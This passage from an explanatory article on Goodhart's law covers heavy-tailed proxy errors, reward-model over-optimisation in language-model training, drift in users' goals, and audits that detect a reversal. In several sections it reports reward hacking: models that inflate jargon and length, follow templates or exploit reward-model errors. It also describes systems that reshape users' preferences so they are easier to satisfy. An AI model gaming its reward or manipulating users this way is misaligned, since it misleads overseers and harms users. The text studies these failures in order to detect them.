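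The rule also fails when the goal itself has a heavy tail, as it might if a few options are vastly better than the rest. Suppose the goal follows a power law with exponent γ. If γ is smaller than β, the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, and the correlation among the top options approaches 1. An option with an extremely high score is then probably extremely good. When γ = 7, β = 3.5 and ε = 1/256, the discrepancy has the heavier tail, but the reversal begins only when one keeps about one option in four million, whereas following the rule of thumb would mean stopping at one in 256.

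According to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem, the correlation turns negative whenever the discrepancy's tail is heavier than the goal's (γ > β), but their proof that it is negative works only when γ exceeds β by more than 1. For a smaller gap, the same formulas give a positive correlation that shrinks to zero as selection strengthens, while the average goal value rises without limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, need the same margin to prove that the average goal value returns to its level before selection. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, though it is no worse than choosing at random.

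El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not solve the case of a log-normal discrepancy, whose logarithm is normal. In their computer calculations, the average of a bounded goal rose, fell, then rose again to a higher level than before. For smaller discrepancies, the average paused instead of falling, then kept rising. They warn about numerical errors in these calculations. The second rise cannot last, because log-normal discrepancies are heavy-tailed enough for the theorem by Kwa and colleagues to apply, and the average must therefore return to its starting value under sufficiently extreme selection.

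Using several proxies at once can allow harder selection before it does harm. Averaging four proxies whose discrepancies are independent and equally large halves ε, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang point out that the average has a tail as heavy as the heaviest of the four. With β = 3.5, averaging four makes huge errors about eight times rarer, which delays the reversal but doesn't prevent it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang instead recommend methods from robust statistics, such as taking the median. The median of three scores is badly wrong only if at least two of them are. If each has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of being far too high, the median has a chance of about 3 in a million. A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, who had also proposed combining many evaluations, thought independence would be very hard to achieve because human raters tend to make the same mistakes.

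### Unlimited harm needs a discrepancy that depends on the goal

When the discrepancy is independent of the goal, selection on the proxy cannot reduce the average goal value below what it would be without selection. A better option needs a smaller discrepancy to pass any given threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* leaves the proof as an exercise. The strong Goodhart's law in the power-law example therefore means that the designers end up worse off than with milder selection, but never worse off than if they had ignored the scores.

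This protection disappears if the discrepancy depends on the goal. In their one theorem that allows this, El-Mhamdi and Hoang take a goal that is never positive and has no lower limit. The discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every goal value, so the proxy is unbiased and its correlation with the goal can be as close to 1 as one likes. Only the tail of the discrepancy changes with the goal value. Its exponent is 5 for the best options and falls towards 4 as options get worse, so worse options have heavier tails. As the threshold rises, worse options make up a growing share of those that pass, and the average goal value of those that pass falls without limit.

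This proves that a proxy can look excellent by the usual measures and still lead to unlimited harm. In the example, however, the typical goal value falls very slowly, only as the square root of the logarithm of the threshold, so it would take extremely hard selection to do much damage. A discrepancy that depended more strongly on the goal could do that damage with much less selection.

Light-tailed error doesn't guarantee that harder selection keeps helping either, if the error isn't independent of the goal. Kwa and colleagues describe a goal that follows a standard normal distribution and a proxy that equals the goal except when the goal value is between −1 and 1, where it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly every option with a proxy value above 10 then comes from this middle range and has a large error, because a goal value of 10 is almost impossible. Kwa and colleagues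 say that the average goal value tends to 0 as selection gets harder, but it should tend to 1, because options near the top of the range need a slightly smaller error to reach a high proxy value. Either way, harder selection soon stops helping, whereas with an independent normal error the average goal value would keep rising without limit.

The assistant's weekly hours are a clearer case of dependence. The error in the designers' straight-line estimate of true wellbeing depends entirely on the hours and has no random part, so this extremal failure doesn't need a heavy tail. A designer can therefore use results about tails to identify the risk of lucky errors, but a proxy that passes every test of its tails may still approximate a curved relationship with a straight line.

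### What changes without independence

Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence and work through two cases. In the first, goal and discrepancy are both normal and may be correlated with each other. Let the goal have variance *a*, the discrepancy variance *b* and the pair covariance *c*. If *a* is larger than *b*, then for a high threshold m the average goal value among the options that pass is approximately

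m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

The expected value of the goal rises in proportion to the threshold. If the goal has variance *a* = 1 and the proxy's error has variance *b* = 0.25, the goal gains 0.8 for each extra point of threshold when the two are independent. When their correlation is 0.5, it gains only 0.71, because good options tend to have inflated scores and less of a high score reflects real merit. When their correlation is −0.5, it gains a full point, because scores tend to understate good options, so an option must be better to reach a given high score. In all three cases, the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero among the top options. As long as the goal and the error are jointly normal, dependence between them changes how fast the goal rises but doesn't turn a positive correlation between proxy and goal negative.

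In the second case, the goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. The discrepancy is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small. Selecting for a high proxy then mostly selects for a huge discrepancy, and therefore a tiny goal value. As selection tightens, the average goal value falls toward zero, the lowest value it can have. If the discrepancy were independent of the goal, the average would only fall back to 1.

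Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the goal value falls faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail. This depends on measuring optimisation pressure by the threshold, because fewer options pass the same threshold when the tail is lighter, which makes the selection stricter. Measuring pressure by the fraction of options kept removes the difference in the limit, where the average goal value is about α whatever the shape of the tail. So the result gives designers no reason to prefer heavy tails.

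Majka and El-Mhamdi use "strong" only when the goal falls to its minimum, so the same result can have different names in papers published a year apart.

| Case | Average goal value as selection tightens | Term in 2024 | Term in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, smaller normal discrepancy | Keeps rising | Weak | Benign |
| Bounded goal, exponential discrepancy | Levels off below the maximum | Weak | Weak |
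| Bounded goal, independent power-law discrepancy | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average | Strong | Weak |
| Discrepancy with its heaviest tail where the goal is lowest | Falls to its minimum | Strong, or "infinite" if there is no minimum | Strong |

The third row matters most to someone reading both papers, because a Goodhart problem described as "weak" may still erase nearly everything that selection had gained.

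### Heavy tails in the rewards of language models

Kwa and colleagues apply these ideas to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. Developers first train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers hope that if the language model stays close to its original behaviour, the reward model will score its answers accurately.

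When rewards are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty can fail to stop a language model from raising its reward without improving its answers. Suppose some extremely rare answers get a reward of a million by mistake. A model that gives such an answer once in 10,000 times raises its average reward by 100. The other 9,999 answers are the same as before, so users see almost no improvement. The KL penalty is also small, because under a heavy tail such answers were not that improbable to begin with. Kwa and colleagues prove that by choosing rarer and rarer answers with higher and higher rewards, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while the penalty shrinks to zero.

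The proof shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and penalty would both grow. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

They then tested which case applies to two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (word fragments that language models process), and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences that a chat model had written. The small model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the chat model's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous.

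Random samples rarely contain extreme values, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one scored 2.24, while the chat model's ordinary text averaged 0.33. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03 but incur a very large KL penalty, because the chat model would almost never write it. If the reward were heavy-tailed, a model could gain a large amount of average reward with only a small KL penalty.

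This evidence is useful but limited. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and both reward models were small even when the paper came out. More fundamentally, Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of the proxy reward because nobody has a formula for true quality. From the reward's light tail, they infer that the discrepancy between reward and true quality is also light-tailed. They acknowledge that true quality and the discrepancy could both have heavy tails that cancel in the reward, but consider this unusual.

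El-Mhamdi and Hoang take that possibility more seriously. If no score is extreme but some options are disastrous, the discrepancy between score and goal is huge for the disastrous options. The outcome then depends on whether any disasters are much larger than any success. They call this reasoning speculative because their main theorems do not cover a discrepancy that depends on the goal. It still points to a gap in the test, because a high-scoring answer can be unsafe even when the distribution of scores is ordinary.

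An earlier result also suggests that light-tailed error is not enough to prevent harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that optimising against a reward model first raised true performance and then lowered it. The decline should not happen if the error is light-tailed and independent of true performance. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error was not independent, because answers that exploit a reward model's errors may also have features that people dislike. They add that the reward models in the earlier study may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open models they tested, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open models too.

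### Which discrepancies have heavy tails?

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers of general-purpose AI should expect the strong Goodhart's law by default. Developers cannot write down what people really want, so they cannot know the tail of the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal. Maier and colleagues say developers can avoid the strong case only if the discrepancy has a thinner tail than the goal. This seems unlikely to them because human preferences have many dimensions that a proxy leaves out, and the discrepancy can grow along any of them. Since nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, they conclude that developers need to limit optimisation.

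The argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously* is weak where it relies on heavy tails, and its worry is more convincing if it rests on dependence between errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that a goal without an upper limit rises indefinitely under selection on the proxy if the discrepancy between the two is independent of the goal and has a tail thinner than every exponential. With a normally distributed goal, a normal discrepancy meets this tail condition even if its standard deviation is twice the goal's and its tail is therefore thicker. Omitting many dimensions from the proxy doesn't by itself make a heavy tail likely, because the sum of many small, independent errors tends towards a normal distribution. But a powerful optimiser could push many errors in the same direction, so they would not be independent.

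Maier and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on the weak step. If a designer cannot tell whether harder selection will help or do great damage, it is reasonable to stop early even if damage is not the more likely outcome. How early depends on what the designer gives up by stopping, which Maier and colleagues don't estimate.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a similar result, called Goldilocks' law. However little information about the true reward a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy lets a sufficiently constrained agent improve on the present level of true reward. But a sufficiently capable agent that maximises expected proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information. The theorem guarantees that a useful proxy and a safe level of pressure exist, but it does not provide a way to find them.

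Nobody knows which real discrepancies have heavy tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that researchers have reported heavy-tailed distributions in language, networks and economics. They suspect that feedback loops between an algorithm and its users also produce them, and they illustrate this with a small simulated recommender. This is a reason for caution, but it isn't a measurement. Kwa and colleagues measured rewards for text, and their results may have little bearing on wellbeing.

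Measuring the tail directly is difficult because it requires knowing the goal for at least a sample of options. Such samples are usually small and biased, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that one must also find out whether the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Even an ideal sample can miss the tail. Suppose the assistant's designers knew the true benefit of 1,000 randomly chosen versions. In the power-law example, about 1 version in 860 has a discrepancy above 1, so there is a 31% chance that none of the 1,000 would. If one did turn up, the designers might well discard it as a mistake in the data.

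## What slow drift in the goal does to a fixed proxy

In all the selection problems above, the goal stayed the same after the designers fitted their proxy, which is unlikely over several years. Proxy drift is the gradual widening of the gap between a fixed proxy and a changing goal. It can make the two negatively correlated even if the errors have no heavy tails, nobody games the proxy and selection never gets stricter.

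Goals move for two reasons. Natural drift comes from changes that would happen without the product, such as people aging, changing jobs or having children. Induced drift occurs when a product changes what its users like or need. For example, a recommender may serve more and more of one kind of video until viewers acquire a taste for it.

### Evidence that goals move

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define the difference between natural and influenced change in a person's reward function, the rule by which the person judges outcomes. In their model, this function can change from one step to the next. Its natural evolution is the distribution of paths it would take if the AI system always did nothing. The system influences the person if its behaviour leads to any other distribution.

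For the hypothetical assistant, this means comparing users with similar people who don't have it. If the best amount of use rises from 10 hours to 14 for users but would have risen to 12 without the product, 2 of the 4 added hours are natural drift and 2 are induced. Calling drift induced doesn't imply that it is harmful. A good tutor, for example, changes what pupils value, which is partly why people hire tutors.

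*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews extensive evidence from psychology, economics and sociology that people's values drift naturally. Values differ between generations depending on how economically secure people were when young. Adolescents are more sensitive to rewards and to their peers, while older people give more weight to close relationships. Hunger and scarcity also change what people choose, but these effects come and go, so a proxy should average over them instead of following them.

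In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how people's answers changed over days when asked which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. 404 people gave usable answers in at least three sessions, with 60 pairs of patients in each. People departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on how hard the pair was. Some repeats fell within a single session, when hardly anyone's values can have changed, so part of this variation is noise.

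The better evidence of drift comes from models that Keswani and colleagues fitted to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, though the rank correlation was only −0.12. For the 153 least stable participants, a model trained on one session generally made more errors as they answered more questions. The researchers could not tell from choices alone whether these people had reconsidered or got tired, and a designer who refits a proxy to new answers faces the same uncertainty.

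### A peak that moves from 10 hours to 14

The following calculation comes from no published paper. It extends the invented example of the assistant, and its numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

Suppose the designers replace their straight line with a proxy fitted to the whole curve, M = 100 − (h − 10)², where h is weekly hours of use, and steer users towards 10 hours. At first, this proxy equals true wellbeing. Then many users start caring for elderly parents, which gives the assistant more useful paperwork to do and raises the best amount of use by d hours. True wellbeing becomes W = 100 − (h − 10 − d)², but the proxy stays the same. The table shows the result for d = 4.

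| Weekly hours | Proxy | True wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 96 | 64 |
| 10 | 100 | 84 |
| 11 | 99 | 91 |
| 12 | 96 | 96 |
| 13 | 91 | 99 |
| 14 | 84 | 100 |
| 16 | 64 | 96 |

Between the old peak and the new one, every step that raises the proxy lowers wellbeing. If the assistant nudges a user from 13 hours, which is close to the best amount, down to 10, the proxy rises from 91 to 100 and wellbeing falls from 99 to 84. Outside this range, the proxy and wellbeing still rise and fall together, since someone at 8 hours would benefit from more use and someone at 20 from less.

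The correlation again depends on which users one counts. Let their hours follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, centred halfway between the two peaks. This is plausible if people's new needs pull them up while the assistant pulls them down. The correlation between proxy and wellbeing is then

(2s² − d²)/(2s² + d²).

The correlation is 1 when there is no drift and turns negative once d exceeds about 1.41s. With s = 2 and d = 4, it is −1/3.

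If the assistant has steered its users successfully, their hours will centre on 10. The correlation is then 1/√(1 + 2d²/s²), which falls towards zero as the peak moves away but never becomes negative. With s = 2 and d = 4, it is +1/3. These users have an average wellbeing of 80, compared with 92 for the group centred on 12 hours, so the correlation is positive in the group that the outdated advice harms more.

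For a group centred c hours above the old peak, the correlation is negative when c(d − c) is greater than s²/2. For a group averaging 11 hours with s = 2, the correlation turns negative once the peak has moved by more than 3 hours. For users who average 16 hours, the correlation is +0.93 after a drift of 4 hours, because nearly all of them are above both the old and new peaks and would benefit from cutting down.

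### How fast the loss grows

Holding users at 10 hours costs them d² points of wellbeing, so the loss depends on how d changes over time. Suppose the peak follows a random walk, with independent monthly steps that average zero and have variance σ². After t months, d is the sum of t steps. When one squares this sum and takes the average, the products of different steps cancel out, which leaves

expected loss = σ² · t.

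The expected loss therefore grows in proportion to time. If the peak moves half an hour up or down each month, the expected loss is 3 points after one year and 12 after four. These are averages over many possible histories, and the loss after four years is below 12 in about two-thirds of those histories.

If the peak instead rises steadily by 0.1 hours every month, the loss after t months is (0.1t)², which is only 1.4 points after one year but 23 after four. This loss overtakes the random walk's expected loss after 25 months, so a designer who looks only at the first year would worry more about the random walk, even though the steady trend does more damage in the long run.

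The goal can also jump. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model both a slow random walk in the values that suit a society and rare, large shocks, such as a technological breakthrough that makes old norms obsolete. Drift and jumps can do the same average damage to a fixed proxy. A 1% monthly chance of a 5-hour jump in either direction adds 0.25 points of expected loss per month, as much as the half-hour steps do. But there is a 62% chance that no jump occurs in four years. The proxy would look perfect until the first jump, which would add 25 points of loss at once.

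The expected loss cannot keep growing in proportion to time forever, because a week has only 168 hours. If something such as the need for sleep pulls the peak back towards its usual level, the expected loss levels off.

Refitting the proxy limits the loss. If the designers survey users every k months and each survey locates the peak with an error of variance τ², the average loss is roughly τ² + σ²k/2. With the half-hour steps and a typical survey error of one hour, the average loss is about 2.5 points with yearly surveys and about 1.1 with monthly ones. More frequent surveys cannot bring the average loss below τ² unless the designers pool several surveys, which means using older data.

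A survey of the average user can miss drift completely. Suppose each user's peak follows its own random walk, so some people need more help each year and others need less. The average peak stays near 10, so the proxy looks correct in every survey, but the average loss still grows by σ² a month. No single target can fix this, so the designers would need a separate target for each user or for groups of similar users.

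### When the product moves the peak

Induced drift can bring the goal closer to the proxy. Suppose the peak has risen naturally to 14 hours, but the designers keep everyone at 10, and habit moves the peak a tenth of the way towards actual use each month. After a year the peak is at about 11.1 hours, and the loss has shrunk from 16 points to 1.3. The proxy is nearly accurate again because the product has changed its users to fit it. The recovery is real if users have learned to manage well with less help. But if they still need the help and have only stopped asking for it, a satisfaction survey will wrongly show a recovery.

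El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender whose designers underestimate its effect on the user. Each item of content is a number, and the user has an intrinsic preference, θ = 0.2. In each round the recommender serves a number, the user answers whether a higher or lower one would be better, and the recommender moves that way. Its step size in round t is ω/t, so the steps shrink as the rounds go on. The user's current preference also shifts towards what the recommender has already served:

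θₜ = (αθ + x₁ + … + xₜ)/(α + t),

where x₁ to xₜ are the numbers served and a smaller α means a more easily addicted user. The designers assume that α is 50, but it is really 5. They therefore expect the intrinsic preference still to make up a third of the user's current preference after 100 rounds, when in fact it makes up less than 5%.

The proxy and the goal both add up the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds and differ only in α. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 values of ω and found a correlation of 0.8 between the two. The highest goal score was 56,539, but the ω with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, less than 2% of the highest goal score.

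El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this simple example suggests feedback loops make dangerous over-optimisation hard to rule out, but that it is not compelling evidence that Goodhart's law applies in practice. They report the goal value of only the single winner, which doesn't establish a negative correlation among the top candidates. Their formula for satisfaction is also extremely steep. Content that misses the user's current preference by 0.003 earns about 53,000 points in a round, while content that misses by 0.03 earns about 1,100, so small misses may explain much of the collapse. The goal also measures closeness to the preference that the recommender has shaped, so a recommender could move the user far from θ and still score well.

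Their point about testing doesn't depend on these details. A company that tests a recommender on last year's logs learns how well it serves the people in those logs. After launch, the recommender serves people whose tastes it has already altered. Even a recommender that learns nothing after launch has this problem, because it still changes its users.

Personal assistants can combine natural and induced drift. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, each assistant keeps an estimate of its user's values and updates it by a fraction λ of the difference at each step. The assistant also pulls the user towards this estimate with strength α (unrelated to the recommender's α), while experience pulls the user towards the values that currently suit society, with strength w. If those values move at a constant speed v, all users are identical and nothing is random, the equations imply that users trail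 behind by

v(1 + α/λ)/w.

With w = 0.1 and no assistant, users are 10 steps of drift behind. Adding an assistant with α = 0.1 increases the lag to 30 steps if the assistant updates slowly, at λ = 0.05, but only to 12 steps at λ = 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues likewise conclude that a fixed strength of alignment risks locking people into outdated values and that a more adaptive approach may be better.

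Tomašev and colleagues also describe a trust trap, in which people use an assistant more when its estimate matches their own values, whether or not those values still suit their circumstances. Heavy use can therefore continue while both the user's values and the assistant's estimate of them become outdated. All of this assumes that assistants pull people towards their past values. There is experimental evidence that chatbots can change someone's opinion on an issue, but that is different from holding a person's values in place for years. The model also counts fitting in with society as utility. Tomašev and colleagues grant that resisting society can be morally necessary, in which case lagging behind it would not be a loss.

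### Proxies that leave something out

A proxy can also go out of date even when people's values never change, because the optimiser changes which of those values matters most. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies a world with several attributes that people care about and a proxy that covers only some of them. More of any attribute is better, each has a lower limit, and all draw on the same limited resources. The AI system moves gradually through the states these resources allow and eventually maximises the proxy.

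Their main example is a platform that cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the wellbeing of its community. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, so the four values add up to 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, this sum rises to 20, when all four values are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and diversity and community wellbeing are at zero.

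The first theorem states that if the system settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lower limit. Otherwise the system could raise the proxy further by lowering an omitted attribute a little more and using the freed resources to increase one the proxy covers.

The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited loss. For every level of utility, the set of states that the resources allow and that are at least that good must be compact (closed and bounded). This means that going far enough in any direction either exhausts the resources or pushes utility below that level. If this condition holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level.

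An example from the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, shows why the loss has no limit. People care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and utility is x + y. Resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20, neither value can go below zero, and the proxy is x alone. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, the system ends with happiness at 4.25, beauty at 0 and utility down from 6 to 4.25. If beauty can fall as low as −10, happiness rises only to 4.32, but utility drops to about −5.7. With a limit of −100, utility drops to about −95.7. The system keeps giving up beauty for tiny gains in happiness because the proxy measures only happiness.

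#### Updating the proxy during optimisation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose changing the proxy as the world changes. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. At the platform's starting point, revenue and engagement have seven times the sensitivity of diversity and community wellbeing, so they are the right attributes to include. When all four attributes are at 5, their sensitivities are equal. Beyond that point, diversity and community wellbeing matter more, and the designers should have stopped the system or replaced the proxy.

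Under a third theorem, raising a proxy that covers the most sensitive attributes also raises utility, as long as the state stays close enough to where the designers chose the proxy. The theorem assumes that the system is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only when doing so helps the proxy. Without that assumption, the system might destroy a huge amount of community wellbeing for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

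The remedy also works only if, between updates, the system keeps the world within the region where the designers' choice of attributes is still right, so a system that works twice as fast needs updates twice as often. Natural drift makes this harder because real needs keep changing while the system is off, whereas in the model switching it off freezes the world. A proxy that was right when the designers paused the system may therefore be wrong when they resume.

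#### Neth's objections

Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee any loss if the omitted attributes cannot fall very far. In the example with happiness and beauty, utility starts at 4, with both attributes at 2, and rises to 4.25. Compactness is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, and proxies can fail for those too.

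Both objections are right about the explanation, but neither refutes the theorem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell set out to prove that utility loss can be unlimited, which is impossible if utility has a lower bound.

Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. When the condition holds, a system that settles at the highest proxy value will leave people worse off than they started. In the example, it holds when happiness and beauty start at 3 each and fails when they start at 2 each. It is also easier for designers to apply, because they only have to ask whether losing something completely could ever be worth it. Sleep clearly meets the condition for users of an assistant that takes up more and more of their week.

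Neth's criticism of the remedy is more damaging. To choose the right attributes at each update, designers must measure every attribute's sensitivity, which requires knowing true utility. If they knew that, they would hardly need a proxy. Neth suggests the more modest rule of stopping when things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. Designers would still have to notice the decline and work out whether the system caused it. He points out that the model leaves out all changes the system didn't cause, including natural drift.

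### Whose wishes should an updated proxy follow?

Refitting works for natural drift because new data reflect what people now need, but after induced drift the data also reflect the product's effect on them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if a recommender showed him some. The first exposure scores −100 by his original wishes, and each later one scores +100 by his new wishes. A system that scores each step by Bob's wishes at the time will therefore change his wishes if it plans at least three steps ahead.

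Keeping the original proxy avoids that incentive but creates others. If the designers first meet Bob after his conversion and fit the proxy to his wishes then, optimizing it will keep him converted, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Periodic retraining may not help, since Bob will say in each new survey that he wants more conspiracy theories. Optimizing a fixed proxy can also push people away from the wishes it represents. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that optimized for his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

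Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a person whose wishes change and find a weakness in each.

| What the system maximises | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction of the wishes held at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction of the wishes held at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to influence |
| Satisfaction of the wishes held at the start | Can lock people into old wishes |
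| Satisfaction of the wishes people would have had without the system | Gives up on helping them develop better ones |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence on wishes allowed | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | Can still favour clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Satisfaction of one set of wishes chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
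| Results that every possible set of wishes rates no worse than doing nothing | May permit only doing nothing |

Kanwal and Tran want designers to govern how preferences develop instead of only satisfying them. They point out that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences on purpose. They also note that asking people what they want can change the answer, so even a survey meant only to refit a proxy can slightly change the preferences it measures. Under their proposal, somebody must still decide which changes are good, so the choice in the table remains.

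The fourth objective is probably the most practical for the assistant. The designers could regularly estimate the best amount of use for new users and make that everyone's target. The target would then follow natural drift but not habits that the assistant created. It would be wrong for users whom the assistant had changed for the better, and it would become harder to estimate as fewer people remained who had never used an assistant.

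## How to find out that a proxy has turned against its goal

When a proxy turns against its goal, the proxy itself keeps improving. The designers of the hypothetical assistant would see weekly hours rise whether wellbeing was rising or falling, so they need evidence about wellbeing that doesn't come from hours of use. They can measure wellbeing more carefully for a small sample of users, compare it with weekly hours among the users or product versions that optimisation now favours, and repeat the comparison regularly. They should also raise weekly hours for a randomly chosen group and measure the effect on wellbeing, because a correlation doesn't establish whether raising hours changes wellbeing.

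### A better measure for a few cases

The better measure, often called the gold measure, is usually too slow or expensive to optimise directly. For the assistant, it could be a long interview with users about their sleep, friendships and work. It doesn't have to be perfect, but its errors must differ from the proxy's. A satisfaction survey would be a poor check on thumbs-up ratings, because a user who enjoys flattery may give high marks on both.

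Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained language models on medical and scientific questions, using a cheap model to judge each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one, about 20 times as expensive, both graded the model's answers to questions from outside the training set. In the main medical run, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, averaging 28.2% over steps 400 to 600, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The reward on the medical training questions averaged 98% late in the run, so someone watching only that reward would not have seen the decline.

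Yang and colleagues check whether the two judges' curves move in opposite directions and ignore the size of the gap between them, because a judge that is always too strict by the same amount lowers its whole curve without changing the curve's direction. By this test, both runs show a reversal late in training. The stronger judge is also a model, and its errors might change as the answers change. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and point to other evidence, such as answers that had come to follow a template.

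The gold measure also needs a sensible score for missing answers. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. Its accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, almost entirely because it stopped giving a final answer. Its responses had grown until they hit the length limit, which probably cut off the conclusion.

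During training, Sahoo and Shenk tracked a "true reward" of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. This reward barely changed, because guessing at random and not answering both average zero. On the test questions, it would have fallen only from 0.10 to about 0.03. The correlation between proxy and true reward over recent responses ended at −0.02, which they interpreted as no relationship rather than a negative one. Over the whole of training, however, the proxy rose while accuracy collapsed, a reversal that the correlation did not show.

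The length limit probably made the correlation even less useful, because by the end nearly every response was about as long as it could be, and a proxy that no longer varies cannot correlate with anything. The assistant's designers would have the same problem if they had pushed every user to a similar number of hours. They should also decide in advance how to count users who refuse the interview or have left the product, since these may be the people it served worst.

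### Audit what the optimiser favours

A random sample can miss failures among the highest-scoring outputs. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two each appear 49% of the time and have true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of only 0.4, but spurious features give it the highest reward. If the reward is 60% acceptability and 40% a spurious score, and that score is 1 for the rare output and 0 for the others, the reward's correlation with acceptability is 0.82. Strong optimisation still makes the worst output the most common one. An audit of 50 random outputs would have a 36% chance of missing that output, while an audit of the highest-scoring outputs would find it immediately.

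The number of audits depends on how strong a correlation the designers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a correlation r at the 5% significance level, they need about

n = 3 + (2.80/artanh r)²

cases, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, from the significance level, and 0.84, from the 80% chance. The table compares audits drawn from the top 1% by proxy value with audits drawn at random, of which only one in 100 falls in the top 1%.

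| Correlation in the top 1% | Audits drawn from the top 1% | Audits drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 47 | about 4,700 |
| −0.3 | 85 | about 8,500 |
| −0.2 | 194 | about 19,400 |
| −0.1 | 783 | about 78,300 |

Errors in the gold measure increase the number of audits needed. If the interview has a correlation of 0.8 with true wellbeing and its errors are independent of the proxy, a true correlation of −0.2 will appear as −0.16, which takes about 305 audits to detect. The formula also assumes roughly normal data, so it is only a guide when the data have heavy tails.

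Comparing averages often takes fewer audits than detecting a correlation. In the earlier power-law example, the correlation was only −0.11 among the top 0.1% of versions, which would take about 650 audits to detect. But the average benefit fell from 0.83 in the top 1% to 0.68 in the top 0.1%, and about 40 audits from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

Designers who have a random sample of audited outputs can use it to estimate how stronger selection on the proxy would affect the goal. In best-of-n sampling, a system produces n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In a post on the mathematics of this method, OpenAI describes an estimator that takes every possible batch of n outputs from the sample and averages the goal values of the top-scoring output in each. The same audits can therefore show how the goal value changes over many levels of optimisation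 pressure. At high pressure, though, the estimate depends on very few outputs. With 200 audited outputs and batches of 100, the highest-scoring output is top in half the batches and the second-highest in another quarter. The designers would then need to audit more of the highest-scoring outputs, as in the table.

### Why pooled data hide a recent reversal

Suppose that at launch, users with one more point on the proxy averaged 0.8 more points of wellbeing. This slope then falls by 0.02 a month because the goal is drifting. It reaches zero at month 40 and is −0.4 at month 60. At month 60, an analyst who pools all the data since launch will find an average slope of +0.2 and conclude that the proxy still works.

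| Month | Current slope | Average over the last 12 months | Average since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +0.4 | +0.52 | +0.6 |
| 40 | 0 | +0.12 | +0.4 |
| 60 | −0.4 | −0.28 | +0.2 |
| 80 | −0.8 | −0.68 | 0 |

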